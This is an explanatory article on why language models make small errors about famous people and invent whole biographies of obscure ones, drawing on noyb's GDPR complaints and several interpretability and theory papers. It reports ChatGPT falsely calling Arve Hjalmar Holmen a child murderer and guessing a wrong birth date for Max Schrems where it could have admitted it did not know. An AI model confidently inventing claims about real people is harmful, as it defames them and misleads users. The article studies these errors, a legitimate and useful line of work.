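# Language model errors about famous people and inventions about obscure ones

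## What the two kinds of error look like

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. People often ask these chatbots who somebody is, and some of the answers are wrong. When the person is famous, the error tends to be a single detail, such as a birthplace, a university or the title of a paper, in an otherwise correct account, and the wrong detail is often plausible for that person. When hardly anyone has written about the person, the model may invent an entire biography. Researchers disagree about whether these are separate faults or the same fault in different degrees, and about which does more damage.

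noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, has brought a complaint against OpenAI over an error of each sort.

### A birth date and a murder conviction

The first complaint went to the Austrian data protection authority on 29 April 2024. It concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong instead of telling users that it lacked the information, according to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024). The man asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. OpenAI refused, arguing that it could not block the date on prompts containing his name without also blocking everything else about him. noyb did not name its client, but Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who runs noyb, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the client.

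noyb left the wrong date out of its announcement, so a reader of it cannot tell whether ChatGPT was out by a day or by ten years. Still, a birth date is about the least remarkable line in any biography. Unless it makes a working lawyer a child or a centenarian, few people would stop at it.

noyb (2025) filed the second complaint with Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority, on 20 March 2025. It reproduces in full the answer ChatGPT gave when Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked who Arve Hjalmar Holmen was. According to the answer, Holmen was the father of two boys, aged 7 and 10, who were found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and he was sentenced to 21 years in prison for murdering them and trying to murder a third son. The answer also described the nation's shock and the wide media coverage, and ended with a remark about mental health and family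 dynamics.

None of this happened. Holmen has no criminal record, and noyb describes him as a "regular person" who has never held public office and whose job keeps him out of view. But the answer was right that he comes from Trondheim and has three sons, as noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) stressed. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reported that the children's ages were also right. In its complaint, noyb claims only that the age difference between his sons is "eerily similar" to the one in the answer, and it blacked out the real figure.

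It is unclear how ChatGPT arrived at the true details, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* noted. Trondheim could be a lucky guess, since Holmen's name is plainly Norwegian and the city is one of Norway's largest. It is harder to guess that he has three sons. But this conversation became public because it was so striking, and if ChatGPT has invented a great many biographies, a few should match their subjects on two or three points by chance. The complaint does not show whether the details came from luck or from some trace of Holmen in the training text.

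OpenAI replied, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, that the answer came from a version of ChatGPT that has since gained online search. noyb agrees that ChatGPT has stopped calling Holmen a murderer, but argues that the model may still contain the false data. Both complaints rely on the accuracy rule in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, and both have moved to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. noyb's case page for the birth date complaint, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending in late 2025. The Holmen complaint was pending when noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) appeared, and Jansen and Meyerdierks's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026) reports that it was still with the Irish regulator in October 2026.

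### The biography of Harry Shearer

Schrems's complaint concerns one date. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, gives an example that better shows how small errors appear in a mostly correct account. The actor Harry Shearer sent him a short biography from Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with Google's search results. In *Why DO large language models hallucinate?* (2025), Marcus went through it with Shearer's help.

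The biography was right that Shearer voiced characters in *The Simpsons* and played the bass player in *This Is Spinal Tap*. But it called him British, when he comes from Los Angeles, and named the bass player "David Stanhill". The character is Derek Smalls, and neither Marcus nor Shearer had heard of any Stanhill. The biography also put Shearer in *Jaws*, which he had nothing to do with, and left out that he co-wrote *Spinal Tap*.

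Marcus suggests that the model called Shearer "British" because he belongs to groups, such as actors, comedians and musicians, that include many Britons, so the word often appears near words that describe him. Marcus did not test this conjecture about one output, but it does fit the pattern. An English-sounding name for a rock bassist and a credit in a famous American film are also the sort of thing that people like Shearer have.

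The example suggests that online search has not put an end to errors like the one in the Holmen case. AI Overviews works alongside a search engine, and Shearer's Wikipedia page would have corrected most of the biography. Newer models also still make such errors when they work from memory. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put 2,925 questions to eight configurations of models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families, with search switched off. Each question described a scientist in terms that fitted two similar people, then added one fact that ruled one of them out. When the two names were the only options, the models chose wrongly between 2.5% and 37% of the time, depending on the configuration. Many of the errors came from models that answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

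### Names for the errors

These errors are usually called *hallucinations*. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses Merriam-Webster's definition, "a plausible but false or misleading response generated by an artificial intelligence algorithm". Usage varies somewhat. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that the model guesses when it could have admitted uncertainty. Hu and colleagues also count text that departs from what the user supplied. Jansen and Meyerdierks count only falsehoods that the model newly generates, which excludes a mistake copied from a bad source. Schrems's birth date is a hallucination under the broader dictionary definition, whatever its source, but Jansen and Meyerdierks's restriction would be hard to apply to it because, according to noyb's complaint, OpenAI never disclosed what data lay behind it.

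*Confabulation* is a term from the study of memory disorders, where it describes patients filling gaps with false memories they believe are real. For a language model, it means filling a gap with a false detail, with no intent to deceive.

A *profile-consistent error* is a false detail that fits true facts about the subject, such as their nationality, period, field or career. *Jaws* is a fair example, since Shearer is an American film actor. "British" is a mixed example, because it contradicts his nationality but fits his line of work. Errors can fit a profile to different degrees, so researchers who sort them this way have to decide which parts of the profile count.

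*Wholesale invention* is an account of a subject in which nearly every specific detail is made up. To measure how much of such an account is false, researchers split it into *atomic claims*, statements that each contain a single checkable fact. The Holmen answer correctly says that he is Norwegian and, according to the account of his home town, that he lives in Trondheim. It falsely says that two of his sons are dead, that somebody found them in a pond, that this happened in December 2020, that a court convicted him, and that his sentence was 21 years. Splitting an answer into claims takes some judgement. For example, the answer never states that Holmen has three sons, but a reader can infer it from the two dead boys and a surviving third, so a checker has to decide whether it counts as a claim.

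### Fame and fit

The usual contrast is between a slightly wrong biography of a celebrity and a made-up life of an obscure person. These cases differ both in how well known the person is and in how well the false detail fits, so the two differences are easy to confuse.

*Subject popularity* is how much people have written about a subject. Outsiders can't count mentions in the training text of most commercial models, so researchers use a stand-in. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses average monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. This measure is rough because it tracks how often people look somebody up, and a specialist with many publications may draw very few visitors.

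Fit is a separate matter, and all four combinations occur.

| | The false detail fits the person | The false detail does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-known subject** | Barack Obama was born in Chicago (Cheang and colleagues) | Gary Marcus has a pet chicken called Henrietta (Marcus) |
| **Little-known subject** | Brenda Johnston was born in Portland (Cheang and colleagues) | Arve Hjalmar Holmen murdered two of his sons (noyb) |

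Obama was born in Honolulu, but his name appears with Chicago in a great deal of text, which can lead a model to give Chicago as his birthplace. Cheang and colleagues found that some errors of this kind follow the same internal path as correct recall. Their Brenda Johnston example illustrates a person about whom the model has no information. The answer "Portland" fits her only in that it is an American city and hers is an English-language name, and a reader has nothing else to check it against. Similarly, an account that gives an obscure Norwegian a Norwegian school and a Norwegian employer could be entirely invented, even though each detail is consistent with the little anyone knows about the person.

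A detail in the right-hand column may clash with the person and still have a source in the text around the name. A reader sent Marcus the sentence about Henrietta in 2023. Marcus owns no chicken, but another Gary, Gary Oswalt, illustrated a book with Henrietta in the title, and Marcus suspects that this was enough to produce the claim. Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly accused innocent man of murdering his children* mentions a court reporter whom ChatGPT accused of child abuse. His name appears next to other people's crimes in much of what he publishes, which may be where the accusation came from. A program that works from which words occur together may assign the claim a fairly high probability, even though it is absurd to somebody who knows the man.

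### Noticing an error and settling it

People who call one of these errors "hard to catch" may mean that it is hard to notice, because nothing about it prompts a check, or hard to settle, because checking turns up no source that confirms or refutes it.

The errors in the Shearer biography are hard to notice but easy to check. Marcus describes truth and untruth mixed so finely, in such an encyclopedic tone, that an uninitiated reader might take it all as fact. Yet anyone who thought to look at Wikipedia could have found most of the answers within seconds. Hu and colleagues are referring to noticing errors, rather than checking them, when they write that errors are difficult to detect if the model sounds confident or the user lacks expertise.

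Holmen knew at once that the claim was false, but a neighbour would have to check. The claim is shocking enough to send some people to a search engine, but the true details make it more believable to somebody who knows that Holmen lives in Trondheim and has three boys. Holmen told noyb he feared that people think "there is no smoke without fire". A neighbour who did search would find nothing, because newspapers don't report that a private citizen did not kill his children. Finding nothing is strong evidence here, since a real case of that kind would have filled the Norwegian press for months. It would have proved very little if ChatGPT had given Holmen the wrong school or employer.

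Claims about famous people can also be hard to check, because whether a source exists depends on the kind of detail as well as on the person. Marcus is a public figure, but his denial is about the only evidence that could settle whether he keeps a chicken.

Since readers may fail at either step, researchers also try to make the model warn them. The simplest warning is *abstention*: the model declines to answer or says that it does not know. That would have been the right response about Holmen, and noyb objects that ChatGPT did not give it when asked for Schrems's birthday. The block that OpenAI offered Schrems was instead a filter on his name, which would have suppressed true statements along with the false one.

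Another approach is to ask a chatbot the same question many times and compare the answers, which can differ because it picks its words partly at random. Scattered answers suggest a guess. The comparison will miss a wrong answer that comes back each time, which is called a *self-consistent error*. noyb reported that ChatGPT repeatedly got Schrems's birthday wrong but did not specify whether it gave one wrong date or several, so it is unclear whether the error was self-consistent.

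Any such method produces a score for how suspect an answer is, and researchers commonly evaluate these scores with *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen error scores as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct answer. Suppose a detector scores three wrong answers and four right ones, which makes twelve pairs of a wrong answer with a right one. If the wrong answer has the higher score in nine of them, the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Because AUROC measures only the ranking, a detector with a high AUROC can still raise more false alarms than true ones if errors are rare.

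## The case that they are different errors with different causes

A language model has stored a lot of information about Barack Obama, so when it gets his birthplace wrong, it has probably picked the wrong piece of that information. It has no information about an unknown person, so it can only give a typical answer. On this view, the two errors may look alike but have different causes, and a remedy for one may do little for the other. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this view in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, whose title they turned into a question when they later revised the paper. They looked for the difference inside two models, then tested whether error detectors and training models to decline to answer worked equally well on both kinds of error. They started from earlier research on how models get facts right.

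### How a model recalls a fact

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, *attention* adds information from other tokens to a token's vector, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) adds an update computed from that vector alone. After the last layer, the model predicts the next word from the final token's vector. To complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", what the model has stored about Beats Music has to reach the vector for "by", and only attention can move information between tokens.

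Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this route by blocking parts of it. They took about 1,200 sentences that GPT-2 completed correctly, and about as many for GPT-J, a larger open model. They stopped the final token from receiving information from chosen earlier tokens, a few layers at a time. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which mattered at earlier layers than the subject's, lowered it by 35% to 45%.

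From this and further tests they described recall in three steps:

1. Early MLP layers load the vector of the subject's last token with many facts about the subject.
2. The relation, such as "is owned by", passes to the final token.
3. Attention uses the relation to pull the matching fact out of the subject's vector.

To check the first step, they converted the subject's vector into its 50 most probable words and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the American football player Joe Montana, the top words included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback", even though the model had not yet reached the part of the sentence that shows which fact about him is needed. They observed the third step in about 70% of predictions, so it is typical but not the only route.

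Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers, in models from 2019 and 2021. Still, the first step suggests how a model could make an error about somebody famous. If Obama's vector encodes Chicago as well as Honolulu, a later step has to select one of them and could select the wrong one.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that models pick out facts more crudely than the three steps imply. They examined attention heads, the separate units that make up attention, mainly in Pythia-2.8b, a small open model. Some heads extract the same fact about a person whatever the question. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head raised the score of "basketball". Other heads respond only to the relation. Given "has the capital city", they raise the scores of many capitals, and they favour much the same ones whichever country the sentence names.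 The model adds up these contributions, and the right answer usually scores highest because both groups of heads raise its score.

This gives the two-error view a plausible mechanism. If the heads that read the subject supply a city with the wrong connection to him, the total may favour Chicago. If the subject's vector holds nothing useful, the answer comes mostly from the heads that read the relation, and the model produces a city typical of such sentences. But Chughtai and colleagues looked only at facts the model ranked among its top ten answers, so they tested neither failure. Their finding also makes a clean division less likely, because if every answer is a sum of both contributions, many errors should come partly from each.

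### Chicago and Portland

Cheang and colleagues propose that a model can reach a wrong answer by the same three steps as a right one. When asked to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the model adds information about places connected with Obama to his vector, and Chicago reaches the final token instead of Honolulu. They offer the statement that Obama studied in Chicago as a source of the confusion. That statement is itself a profile-consistent error, since Obama worked and taught in Chicago but studied elsewhere.

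The model has no stored facts about Brenda Johnston to retrieve. It answers "Portland" because the sentence structure requires a city, and it might have given the same answer for many other names.

They call the first kind an *associated hallucination*, a wrong answer that depends strongly on what the model has stored about the subject, and the second an *unassociated hallucination*, one that depends little on the subject. Neither definition mentions fame. One of their examples of an unassociated hallucination is that Obama was born in Tokyo. That answer differs from Chicago, which is also wrong, in how the model arrived at it, so sorting the errors requires looking inside the model.

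### Sorting the errors

They built 12,293 prompts from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. Each prompt asks for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, in the form "The name of the father of Joe Biden is". They left out birthplaces because a correct answer could be a city, a state or a country, so the Obama and Johnston examples are illustrations rather than results.

Two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, completed every prompt by always choosing the most probable next word. A program compared their answers with Wikidata, and another language model judged the ones that did not match exactly.

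For each wrong answer, the researchers ran the prompt again with attention from the subject's tokens blocked, so that the model in effect saw "The name of the father of … is". Then they measured how much the probabilities of the next word had changed, using the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. Let P be the probabilities with the name visible, Q the probabilities with the name blocked, and M the average of the two. Then

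JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M),

where KL(P ‖ M) is the sum, over all possible next words, of P(word) × log₂[P(word) / M(word)]. The result is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they share no possible words.

Suppose a model can only answer "Chicago" or "Portland", and gives each a probability of 50% when the name is blocked. If Obama's name raises the probability of "Chicago" to 90%, the divergence is about 0.15, so the answer depends on his name. If Brenda Johnston's name raises the probability of "Portland" to 55%, the divergence is about 0.002, so the answer hardly depends on her name.

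An error counted as associated if its divergence exceeded the average for correct answers. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors, so only about 16% of its errors were associated. Mistral's figures were similar.

The threshold probably makes that share look smaller than it is. Many correct answers must fall below the average for correct answers, and half of them do if the scores are spread evenly around it. An error that depended on the subject as much as those answers did would still count as unassociated. The threshold also divides a continuous quantity in two, so the sorting alone can't show that there are two kinds of error. The evidence for that has to come from other differences between the groups.

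### Differences inside the models

Cheang and colleagues next disturbed the route at three points: the subject's vectors, the attention from the subject to the final token, and the final token's vector. These interventions changed the output a great deal for correct answers and associated errors, but less for unassociated errors. This evidence is partly circular, because the researchers had sorted the errors into these two groups by blocking that same attention.

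Other differences follow less directly from how the errors were sorted. In LLaMA, the subject's vectors were about 99% as large for associated errors as for correct answers. For unassociated errors they were about 96% as large from the first layer, and the gap widened in the middle layers. The researchers traced this to the MLP weights, which respond more strongly to vectors that line up with what the model learned in training. A gap of four percentage points is small, but it appears before the model reaches the final token, so it can't be a by-product of the answer.

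The contrast is clearer in the final token's vector. The researchers compared these vectors across prompts using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way. In the early layers the similarity was about 0.9 for every group. By layer 25 it had dropped to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, because each vector contained information about a different person. For unassociated errors it had dropped only to about 0.5. The model evidently represents questions about unknown people in much the same way, since little information about the person reaches the final token.

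LLaMA also spread its probability over many candidate names when it made unassociated errors, but concentrated it on one or a few when it made associated errors, as it did when it was right. This strongly supports a practical difference between the two, because an outsider who could see the probabilities would notice the uncertainty behind unassociated errors but would have no such warning of associated ones.

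### Fame and the mix of errors

Cheang and colleagues also divided the people into three groups by popularity. In the least popular group, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors, which leaves about 5% correct. In the most popular group, 34% of its answers were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors, which leaves about 52% correct.

Associated errors become more common with popularity, but even in the most popular group, about seven errors in ten were unassociated. Most of the wrong answers about well-known people therefore did not come from mixing up stored facts.

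The questions themselves may explain much of this, since a famous person's mother can be obscure. A small model may have stored a lot about an actor's films but nothing about the actor's parents, and would then have to fill a gap for the actor just as it does for Brenda Johnston. "Most popular" also means most popular within this sample, which may include many people few readers would recognize.

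It is also unclear from the figures whether fame makes a mix-up more likely when the model has some information to draw on. Excluding unassociated errors, about 21% of answers were wrong in the most popular group (14 out of 66) and about 17% in the least popular (1 out of 6). The second figure comes from such small rounded percentages that the true value could easily be half or one and a half times as large. Associated errors may be rare for obscure people mainly because the model rarely gives informed answers of any kind about them.

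The two-error view is better supported as a claim about errors than about people, because almost all errors about obscure people were of one kind while errors about popular people were a mixture.

### Detectors

If the two errors differ inside the model, a detector that reads the model's internal state should catch one more easily than the other. Cheang and colleagues trained each detector on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, then tested it on 200 of each. They also tried the probability of the answer and the popularity of the subject, neither of which requires access to the internal state. The table gives the AUROC for each signal.

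| Signal | LLaMA, associated errors | LLaMA, unassociated errors | Mistral, associated errors | Mistral, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector of the subject's last token | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention from the final token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Vector of the final token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
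| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Every signal detected unassociated errors much better than associated ones. The probability of the answer was no better than chance at distinguishing associated errors from correct answers, so the model was on the whole as confident in these mistakes as in correct answers. Asking the same question repeatedly showed the same gap, with an AUROC of about 0.84 for unassociated errors and 0.62 for associated ones, which suggests that many associated errors are self-consistent errors.

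The difference also matters when choosing a cut-off. At its strictest reported setting, LLaMA's final-token detector caught at least 83% of unassociated errors and flagged under 4% of correct answers. The equivalent detector for associated errors caught 43% of them and flagged 23% of correct answers.

Cheang and colleagues describe the internal states of correct answers and associated errors as indistinguishable, but the detector's score of 0.69 is clearly above the 0.5 expected from chance. This weakens the argument somewhat. The detector is poor, but it does pick up some difference, and a larger training set or a better method might pick up more.

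Second, a detector can do well on unassociated errors just by identifying obscure people, because correct answers are mostly about better-known people and these errors are mostly about obscure ones. A count of Wikipedia views, which contains no information about what the model did, scored 0.87 on LLaMA's unassociated errors, against 0.93 for the best internal signal. Comparing right and wrong answers about equally popular people would show how much the internal signals add beyond popularity.

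### Training a model to decline

The strongest evidence for the two-error view comes from *refusal tuning*, in which researchers train a model further on questions it got wrong, with a refusal as the new target answer, hoping it will also decline other questions it would get wrong. Cheang and colleagues did this separately for each kind of error. They paired 1,000 errors with refusals, kept 1,000 correct answers unchanged, and tested the tuned model on 200 new examples of each group.

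After training on unassociated errors, LLaMA declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of the questions that had produced associated errors and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly.

The last two figures together show that LLaMA was no more likely to decline a question it would get wrong through association than one it would get right, so for associated errors the training was no better than declining at random.

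Training on associated errors did not solve the problem either. LLaMA then declined 33% of new questions of that kind and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated errors. The researchers attribute this to the variety of associated errors. Each follows from facts about a particular person, so the training examples have no common feature for the model to learn.

A rough calculation shows what such training might do to answers about popular people. If 100 answers had the proportions of LLaMA's most popular group (52 correct, 14 associated errors and 34 unassociated errors) and the refusal rates from the first experiment applied, about 37 correct answers, 10 associated errors and 6 unassociated errors would remain. Accuracy among the answers given would rise from 52% to about 69%, but the model would withhold 15 correct answers. Most of the remaining errors would be associated. The calculation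 assumes that refusal rates are the same at every level of popularity, which is doubtful, but it illustrates why errors of the Obama kind could dominate in a model trained to decline, even if they were a minority beforehand.

The training was light, a single pass over 2,000 examples that adjusted a small set of added weights, so other training might still teach a model to decline associated errors. But the two kinds of error responded differently to the same training, which would be surprising if they differed only in name.

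### Association and fit

"Associated" describes how the model produced an answer, and "profile-consistent" describes whether the answer fits the person. The associated errors are not the same set as the profile-consistent ones.

An error can be plausible even when it doesn't come from something associated with the person, as Portland is for Brenda Johnston. If ChatGPT gave Max Schrems a birth date a few years off, the date would fit his career whether it came from a confusion with a colleague or from the typical age of a campaigning lawyer.

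An error that comes from an association can also conflict with the person's profile. If the claim about Gary Marcus's chicken came from the first name he shares with an illustrator, it depended on his name.

The blocking method has a related weakness, because hiding a name also hides its spelling. A model with no information about Arve Hjalmar Holmen could complete "The name of the father of Arve Hjalmar Holmen is" with a Norwegian man called Holmen, because fathers and children often share a surname. Hiding the name would change that answer, perhaps by enough to make the error count as associated, even though the model has no information about this particular man. Cheang and colleagues left out questions about citizenship partly because a name can reveal the answer, but a name can also reveal something about a person's parents.

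The results are therefore only indirect evidence about the slightly wrong biography. They show that some errors closely resemble correct recall inside the model and are hard to detect, but not how many of the believable mistakes in a celebrity's biography are of this kind.

The results also may not fully carry over to the chatbots people use. LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B are small, and the versions tested simply continue text. Each prompt was a single unfinished sentence to be completed with a name or a date, which left little room for "I don't know". A chatbot might have declined to answer many of the prompts that led to the 7,381 unassociated errors, particularly if its name recognition, the internal signal that a name belongs to something it has information about, helps control when it declines. The researchers acknowledge that they did not study long answers, commercial models or models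 that reason at length before answering.

### Scientists with similar lives

Scientist QA, a set of questions by Hu and colleagues about pairs of similar scientists, offers a partial check on newer models. It can show whether a model had the relevant facts when it chose wrongly.

The test drew on 9,090 scientists with Wikipedia pages. Software compared their profiles, with the names removed, to find the most similar pairs, and Gemini then wrote the questions. In one example, the model being tested had to choose whether Albert Einstein or Edward Witten was the theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lectures and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The answer is Witten. In separate conversations, the model also had to say whether each man had won the prize.

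When models chose the wrong scientist, they had answered both separate questions correctly in 36% to 80% of cases, depending on the configuration, and had failed both in at most 5.5%. When the researchers supplied the two profiles with the question, six of the eight configurations made no errors and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The models could compare two people when given the facts, but they didn't always recall the right fact on their own.

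Contrary to what one might expect, Hu and colleagues found that every configuration made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous scientist, as was the case in 61.3% of questions. They measured fame with a score that combined the length of each scientist's Wikipedia page, its views and its external links. GPT-5.2 with a high reasoning setting was wrong on 8.2% of the questions where the wrong candidate was more famous and 13.5% of the others. Errors were also rarer when at least one of the pair ranked in the top 1% for fame.

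The researchers conclude that links between particular people and particular attributes, such as institutions, awards and roles, explain the errors better than fame does. In their formal model, the odds of a wrong answer depend on how often the training text contains the misleading link compared with the one the question needs. "Special relativity", for example, appears with Einstein so often that a language model may answer with his name even when the question describes somebody who did not formulate the theory. The derivation assumes that the rest of the question barely changes the odds between the two candidates, which comes close to assuming the failure it is meant to explain. The researchers also had no access to the training text, so they could not count the links.

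Some of the other results do support the conclusion. When a model got exactly one of the separate questions right, it chose the wrong scientist more often if it had missed the fact that ruled out that scientist than if it had missed the fact about the right one. This held in all eight configurations, though in one the gap was under two percentage points. This pattern may also explain why fame helped. To reject Einstein, a model has to recall that he won the Nobel Prize, which is easier than recalling the same fact about a lesser-known physicist.

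All eight configurations failed the same ten questions, including one with Jennifer Doudna and Frances Arnold as options, whose answer depended on an award. Hu and colleagues take these failures as signs of associations that different models share. A faulty answer key would produce the same pattern, although the researchers checked the questions and removed invalid ones.

Errors of this sort were also hard to detect. On a small LLaMA model, detectors that read internal states reached an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.66, and detectors based on uncertainty reached 0.53 to 0.58. These figures are close to those Cheang and colleagues found for associated errors. A checker that had the two scientists' full profiles reached 0.99.

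Scientist QA covers only one of the two proposed kinds of error. Everyone in it has a Wikipedia page, every question is a choice between two names, and the paper makes no claims about inventions caused by missing knowledge. The researchers also did not trace what happened inside the models, so we don't know whether the blocking test would count these errors as associated. Knowledge still made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a high reasoning setting chose the wrong scientist in 2.6% of cases when it had both facts right, and in 28.9% when it had missed at least one.

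## The case that both are guesses made with more or less knowledge

A simpler account attributes both kinds of error to the same process. A language model always produces a likely continuation of the text, and whatever it has stored about the subject narrows the range of likely continuations. This range is narrow for a famous person, so the model gets most details right and its errors tend to be close to the truth. It gets most details wrong for an obscure person because it has stored too little to narrow the range much.

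The same process could produce both occasional slips in a famous person's biography and wholesale invention in an obscure person's. Suppose each biography contains ten details. If the model has a 95% chance of getting each one right, as it might for a famous person, the average biography contains half an error, and about six in ten contain none. If the chance is 10%, as it might be for an obscure person, nine details in ten are wrong on average. The invented biography may still be coherent, because the model predicts each detail from text that includes the earlier ones.

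### Three titles for one dissertation

Adam Kalai of OpenAI, the first author of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, is well known among machine learning theorists but little known outside the field. In May 2025, he and his colleagues asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of his dissertation.

| | Title | University | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2001 |
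| **GPT-4o** | Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2002 |
| **DeepSeek** | Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning | Harvard | 2005 |
| **Llama** | Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games | MIT | 2007 |

Any of the three wrong titles could belong to a thesis in Kalai's field. GPT-4o came closest, with the right university, a year off by one and two of the right topics. If all three models were guessing, GPT-4o had more information to guess from. But nobody examined the models' internals, and GPT-4o may instead have confused the thesis with something else Kalai wrote.

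*Why Language Models Hallucinate* also reports a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. A guess at a dissertation title can be partly right because a person's field limits what they write about. But a person's career gives no clue to their birthday, so reading more about Kalai would not help a model guess his unless the text included the date. Knowledge of a person therefore narrows the range of plausible guesses only for details that depend on other facts about them.

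### A birthplace guessed from more and more information

A birthplace does depend on other facts. Suppose that Karen Holm, an invented Danish architect, was born in Aarhus in the 1920s, and that the training text does not include where she was born. The table gives the probability a model might assign to each answer. All the figures below are also invented.

| What the model has to go on | Copenhagen | Aarhus (correct) | Elsewhere in Denmark | Outside Denmark |
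|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 10% | 3% | 12% | 75% |
| Name and nationality | 35% | 12% | 48% | 5% |
| Name, nationality, profession and decade | 50% | 20% | 28% | 2% |

If the model picks answers in proportion to these probabilities, it is wrong 97% of the time with the name alone, 88% with the nationality added and 80% with everything. The share of its wrong answers that name a place in Denmark rises from 23% to 94% and then 98%. Copenhagen, where a reader might well expect a Danish architect to come from, accounts for 10% of the wrong answers at first and 63% at the end.

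As a model's knowledge increases, its errors come to fit Holm much faster than they become rare. Most of this improvement in fit comes from her nationality, which a model can learn from one passing mention. A model that always chose its most likely answer would output Copenhagen in both of the lower rows and be wrong both times.

No text connected Holm with Copenhagen, so a believable error is poor evidence that a model has much information about somebody.

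### Why rare facts lead to errors

Kalai and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect guesses of this kind from a *base model*, one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training as a chatbot. They compare writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random plausible falsehoods. Any language model can take it: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above a cut-off, and reject it otherwise. If each question has V valid answers and E wrong ones, and the cut-off is 1/E, then

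error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ.

The last term, δ, measures *calibration*, or how well the model's probabilities match the text it learned from. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the answers it would accept and the share of the training text those answers make up.

A model that has never come across a person has no information about their birthday, so it gives every date a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, which puts the cut-off at 1/364. Every date falls just below that, so the model rejects them all, including the right one, and sorts half the statements wrongly. Doubling this error rate of 1/2 gives 1. Subtracting V/E, which is 2/364 because "I don't know" also counts as valid, and δ, which is zero, gives a minimum error rate of at least 99%. A model that picks dates at random is wrong 364 times in 365, or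 about 99.7% of the time.

A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. But if the training text gives dates, that model would be poorly calibrated, with a large δ. Standard training tends to reduce δ, because whenever it is above zero, the model could predict the text better by rescaling its probabilities. Later training may not preserve calibration, which is why Kalai and colleagues consider these errors inevitable only in base models.

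They use a method from Alan Turing to estimate how often a model will lack the fact it needs. In a sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people whose birthday never appeared. A calibrated base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The full theorem subtracts δ and corrections for chance and the number of possible answers. With 100 million statements, those corrections come to about two percentage points.

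Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this link by varying how many facts appeared only once in the training data. They first trained very simple models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 film records. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. Four small language models trained on invented biographies also produced fewer false biographies when more of the training biographies were repeated.

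Miao and Kearns could lower the error rate without teaching a model much more. When they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times late in training, the smallest model wrote about 40% fewer false statements, while its accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly level. In two of the other models, late repetition made things worse. Miao and Kearns think the smallest model had shifted towards facts it was highly confident about. Such a shift helps when the model can choose what to write about, but it does little for somebody who asks about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, because the question has already fixed the subject.

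The theorem covers arbitrary facts that a model has seen rarely or never, and it assumes that people ask about facts in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. If private citizens make up a larger share of the questions than of the text, the error rate could be higher. But the theorem does not explain a mistake about a fact that the text repeats thousands of times. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, and they list other causes of error, such as falsehoods in the training text. Their argument accounts well for errors about Karen Holm and an obscure dissertation, but poorly for one about Obama's birthplace.

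### When a guess pays

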